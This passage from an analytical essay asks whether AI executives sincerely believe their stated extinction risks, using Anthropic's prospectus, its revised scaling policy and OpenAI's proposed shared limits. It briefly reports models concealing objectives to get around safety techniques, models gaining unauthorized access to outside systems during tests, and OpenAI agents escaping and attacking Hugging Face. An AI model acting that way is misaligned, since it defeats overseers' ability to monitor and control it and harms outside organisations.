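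Apart from Coxon's resignation and the students' early departures, nearly all of this evidence consists of what people said. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it too, so signing can't have taken much courage. Neither Sun nor Field and colleagues followed what researchers did after the conversations, such as whether they objected when a launch date left too little time for safety tests, or turned down a promotion to work on making models more powerful.

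## Which evidence would show a divided belief

The earlier cases supplied different kinds of evidence. Germany's surrender tested the reason the Los Alamos scientists gave for building the bomb, and Livermore's designers told interviewers how they felt. The mortgage traders showed what they expected to happen by buying houses, as Stockton Rush did by making his last dive. For AI, the evidence includes executives' private letters and one former employee's resignation, which cost him his shares.

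To find a divided belief, we need to know both what a person sincerely says and what they do when the danger ought to affect a decision. The table shows what each of the four explanations predicts about an AI leader who publicly puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent. These predictions are inferences, and several are only tendencies.

| Evidence | Exaggeration for effect | Divided belief | Motivated reasoning | Considered gamble |
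|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | Less worried than in public | Worried when discussing risk, but ignores it when discussing money or hiring | Worried, and sure that rivals are worse | Same estimate as in public, with the case for stopping worked through |
| Personal planning | Ignores the risk | Ignores the risk until someone mentions it | Assumes that his own side will prevent the worst | Reflects the risk where planning can help |
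| Statements made under legal liability | General warnings that commit him to nothing | Full warnings beside plans that assume they won't come true | Full warnings, with too much confidence in the company's own care | Full warnings, with reasons for going ahead anyway |
| Stopping conditions set in advance | None, or too vague to apply | Clear, but he overlooks them as they approach | Clear, but he finds reasons to revise them as they approach | Clear, with any exceptions stated at the start |
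| Conduct after a stated reason falls away | Carries on | Carries on until someone points it out | Finds a new reason | Stops, or relies on another reason he gave earlier |
| A vivid reminder with no new information | Little change | Acts differently, though his estimate stays the same | Disputes the reminder or its relevance | Little change |

### Letters and household plans

The founders' private emails are already evidence against pure exaggeration. Future emails may be less useful, because executives have now seen a court publish their rivals' correspondence and have good reason to write more carefully.

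Household plans are weaker evidence of a divided belief than they seem. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 25 percent chance also thinks his children have a 75 percent chance of growing up, so having children doesn't contradict his estimate. Buying a house doesn't contradict it either, since he'll probably need somewhere to live. The engineer's pension plan showed that a sincere estimate should change a person's savings very little. It should change a billionaire's savings even less, since he could never spend all the money.

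Changes over time would be more informative. Suppose an executive's estimate rises from 5 to 25 percent, and he then puts off fewer of the things he wants to do and takes out the longest loan he can get. He is apparently using the estimate in his personal decisions. If he changed nothing, we would learn much less, because he may like his life as it is. There seems to be no study of AI executives like the one of mortgage traders' homes.

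### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if it contains false statements or omits important facts. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks. The prospectus warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization". The filing also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

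Some of the disclosures are awkward for a company that presents itself as careful. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company also conceded that its need to build the best models could conflict with safety, since capabilities might improve faster than its safeguards.

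These statements are better evidence that the company isn't playing the danger down than that it isn't exaggerating it. A company can expect lawsuits if it hides a known danger, but it usually has little to fear from listing one that never arrives. Lawyers might therefore include extinction even if every executive privately thought it absurd. Evan Hubinger had also said publicly that the chance was above 10 percent. The State of AI, a website that discussed the filing in advance, pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, its head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it.

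The length of the warnings doesn't show much either. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products don't threaten humanity, used 50,400. A company can also truthfully warn that AI "could" pose an existential risk whether it puts the probability at 1 percent or 25 percent.

Critics think Anthropic's IPO filing is not candid enough. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If Mowshowitz is right, that counts against the theory that executives talk about extinction to impress investors, because investors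 were more likely to study this document than any other.

A document that treats the end of humanity as something that "could adversely affect our business" does not by itself show compartmentalization, because the form requires that way of writing. The State of AI explains that securities law assumes the worst possible outcome is financial.

The business plan is more revealing. On Mowshowitz's reading, it centres on "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet Ortutay quotes a warning in the same filing that AI's contribution to research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The company is planning to do what it warns about. We would expect this from a divided belief, but also from a gamble by people who think that rivals will close the loop anyway and with less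 care. We can't tell which from the filing, and a team of lawyers and managers wrote it, so it is only indirect evidence of what Amodei believes.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for stronger models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic set this stopping condition in advance and didn't make it depend on what competitors did.

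Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others went on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

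In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Meanwhile, the US government had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. The announcement cites a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

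The new policy kept two circumstances in which Anthropic would delay development:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can greatly speed up research, clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, and Anthropic can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.
- Every competitor with such a model has shown that it can contain the risk, and Anthropic hasn't matched their safeguards.

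Both are hard to satisfy in a close race. The duty to delay in the first also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic's main argument was not new. AI companies had been citing dangerous rivals since 2015, so Anthropic could have included an exception for them in 2023. Adding one later, as models approached the thresholds, is what motivated reasoning predicts. The company also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others didn't, "has not yet arisen".

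On a more favourable reading, the slow response of governments and the poor quality of the tests were new information to Anthropic. The company announced the change before reaching the highest levels, although it could instead have kept the promise and quietly defined those levels so that compliance was easy. The earlier policy had also affected its conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it says it took such precautions even when it wasn't sure a model had crossed the line. It also says those protections came at a reasonable cost. It kept the conditions that were practical to meet and dropped those that might have stopped it. Either a considered gamble or motivated reasoning could produce that pattern, but the change of policy doesn't look like forgetfulness.

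One part of the new policy helps tell the two apart. If Anthropic thinks the risk from systems like its own is high but goes ahead partly because competitors would create the risk anyway, it has to publish its comparison with those competitors, and its board has to approve. Outsiders can then check the company's estimate of what would happen without it, which is the estimate that bias is most likely to distort.

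The same policy requires regular reports on the risk from the company's models. Such a report can rate one model's risk as "low" while the chief executive puts the risk to civilisation at 25 percent without any contradiction, because the report covers one company's current systems and his estimate covers every developer's systems for years to come. Small risks from many releases add up, as in Häggström's example, and later models may be far more dangerous than today's.

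### A limit for every company

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. For executives who say they can't slow down alone, this was close to an offer to slow down together. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely words.

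In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show at each step that their safeguards work before going further. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

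Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to work on shared ones. But he objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He also argued that companies could game the measure and that a cap would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

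These proposals could serve as a removal test, as Germany's surrender did at Los Alamos. Someone who races only because his rivals do should accept a limit that also binds them, if outsiders can verify it. Anthropic has given that reason in its policy, and Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Kaplan's objections are good, although motivated reasoning would also lead someone to find fault with a particular limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider slowing AI urgent but still think that perplexity can be gamed and that other proposals are better. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that models anyone can download have kept improving at 52 percent of the usual speed even when perplexity stays the same. If that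 holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a perplexity cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It would be more worrying if Anthropic later rejected a limit that did cover reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has given something up for its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. That pause is evidence of sincerity, but it also weakens the claim that a company can't slow down alone, even briefly.

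Nobody has passed or failed the test yet. OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a company would pass it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, noted that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. A limit that covered only American companies would also leave out China, and Amodei could refuse it without inventing a new reason, because he has said all along that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that an international agreement is probably necessary, and favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious.

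These leaders also give reasons besides rivals. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of what it can do for science and medicine. An executive with that view might honestly reject a limit even if every country had signed it. The test would work only if he said beforehand how much delay he would accept if nobody else could get ahead.

### How much one finding can show

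Suppose an executive signs a worldwide agreement on a limit that covers every serious rival, that inspectors can check, and that would delay his next model by six months. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this should change our view of him. For each explanation, we multiply the probability we gave it beforehand by the chance that he would sign if it were true. We then divide each result by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent.

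These chances of signing the agreement are invented. An exaggerator has a 20 percent chance, because he sees little danger and would mostly avoid the sacrifice. A motivated reasoner has a 30 percent chance, because he would usually find a flaw in the agreement. Someone with a divided belief has a 50 percent chance, because the negotiations might bring the risk to mind, or he might be thinking about the product launch instead. Someone making a considered gamble because of rivals has an 80 percent chance, because he no longer has that reason to gamble.

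| | Exaggeration | Divided belief | Motivated reasoning | Considered gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that he signs | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| **Weight after he signs** | **11%** | **28%** | **17%** | **44%** |
| Chance that he signs if the limit protects his company's lead | 70% | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| **Weight after he signs** | **23%** | **25%** | **23%** | **28%** |
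| Chance that he signs if a gambler would build mainly for the benefits | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| **Weight after he signs** | **14%** | **36%** | **21%** | **29%** |

With the first set of chances, the probability of a considered gamble rises from 25 to 44 percent (80 out of 180). That makes it the leading explanation, though it is still more likely wrong than right. If his company is ahead and the limit would keep it there, almost anyone in his position would sign, so his signing is weak evidence. If a gambler would be building mainly to cure diseases, he would be less willing to accept a delay, and divided belief becomes the leading explanation.

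The result also depends on the starting weights. A cynic who began with 70 percent on exaggeration and 10 percent on each of the others would still put exaggeration at 47 percent after the first calculation. For someone who started with equal weights, a second finding with the same chances would raise the probability of the considered gamble from 44 to 63 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. It may not be independent, because a company that signs one agreement for publicity would probably sign another for the same reason.

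The calculation also assumes that only one explanation can be true, though several could be true at once. Its main use is to make people state how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong. Critics who think AI leaders are lying and supporters who think they are heroic can both take a signature as confirmation, but they would have more trouble writing down probabilities that justified doing so.

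### Why values can look like disbelief

People with very different beliefs can behave identically if they want different things. Suppose two executives each count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and build if their expected gain is larger than their expected loss. The first puts the risk at 25 percent and the value of a good outcome at 50, so he expects to gain 37.5 (75 percent of 50) and lose 25. The second puts the risk at 2 percent and the value of a good outcome at 10, so he expects to gain 9.8 and lose 2. Both build, so someone who saw only their conduct couldn't tell which of them feared a catastrophe.

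Values could account for most of the other signs in the same way. An executive may fill his letters with share prices because he cares about money, even though he fully believes his warnings. He may leave his pension alone because he wants his children to have it if they survive. He might weaken a promise to pause because he came to care more about the patients who would die waiting for a cure. If rivals agreed to stop, he might carry on because he had always wanted to build the technology himself. In each case, we might wrongly conclude that his beliefs were divided.

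We can limit this problem by asking people about their values early. An executive could say how large a risk he would accept for a given benefit, as Scott Aaronson did when he set his limit at 2 percent. If the executive later builds a system with a risk above his own limit, he can't justify it by the values he declared, though he can still say that stopping would be riskier.

### When the danger becomes vivid

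The clearest sign of a divided belief would be a change in conduct after something, such as a film, made the danger vivid without adding any information. Someone with a divided belief already accepts that the danger is real but doesn't use that belief when he decides, and a vivid reminder may lead him to use it. A person making a considered gamble has already taken the danger into account, so the film should hardly change his decision. It also shouldn't change the decision of someone who exaggerates the danger but thinks it is small. Stable values can't easily explain the change in conduct, because the person still wants the same things as before.

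A company could test this on its own managers. Suppose all of them have read a report about an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers. The company picks half of them at random to read it again, while the others watch a reconstruction containing the same facts. Each manager privately estimates the risk of a similar incident before and after. Two weeks later, each decides how long to delay a new model for extra tests.

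| What happens among those who watched | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They give the same estimate but choose a longer delay | Divided belief |
| They give a higher estimate and choose a longer delay | They treated the film as new evidence |
| They give the same estimate and choose the same delay | The decision already reflected the risk, or they never believed in it |

The first result would still need a follow-up, because a vivid film, like the glass walkway, can frighten people into doing more than their beliefs justify. A month later, the researchers could ask the managers about their decisions. A manager whose belief had been divided should say that he ought to have waited longer all along, while one who had merely been frightened might call his decision an overreaction.

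Real events seldom give such a clean test. Hiroshima made the bomb's victims vivid to Frank Oppenheimer and Robert Wilson, but they also learned from it that the government hadn't held the harmless demonstration they had hoped for.

OpenAI's pause is hard to interpret for the same reason. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The vividness of the incident may have prompted the pause, but the incident also showed that the company's controls had failed, and anyone with consistent beliefs would respond to that.

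Altman's later essay suggests a divided belief a little more strongly. One of its main arguments is that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding", as Faisal quotes it. That argument doesn't depend on the Hugging Face incident, and Altman was already calling superhuman AI a threat to human existence in 2015. If he accepted the argument for years and acted on it only after seeing his own company's agents escape, his belief had probably been divided. But he also had other reasons to act by then, because AI had become far more powerful, his staff had asked for tools to slow it down, and his main competitor had called for a slower pace.
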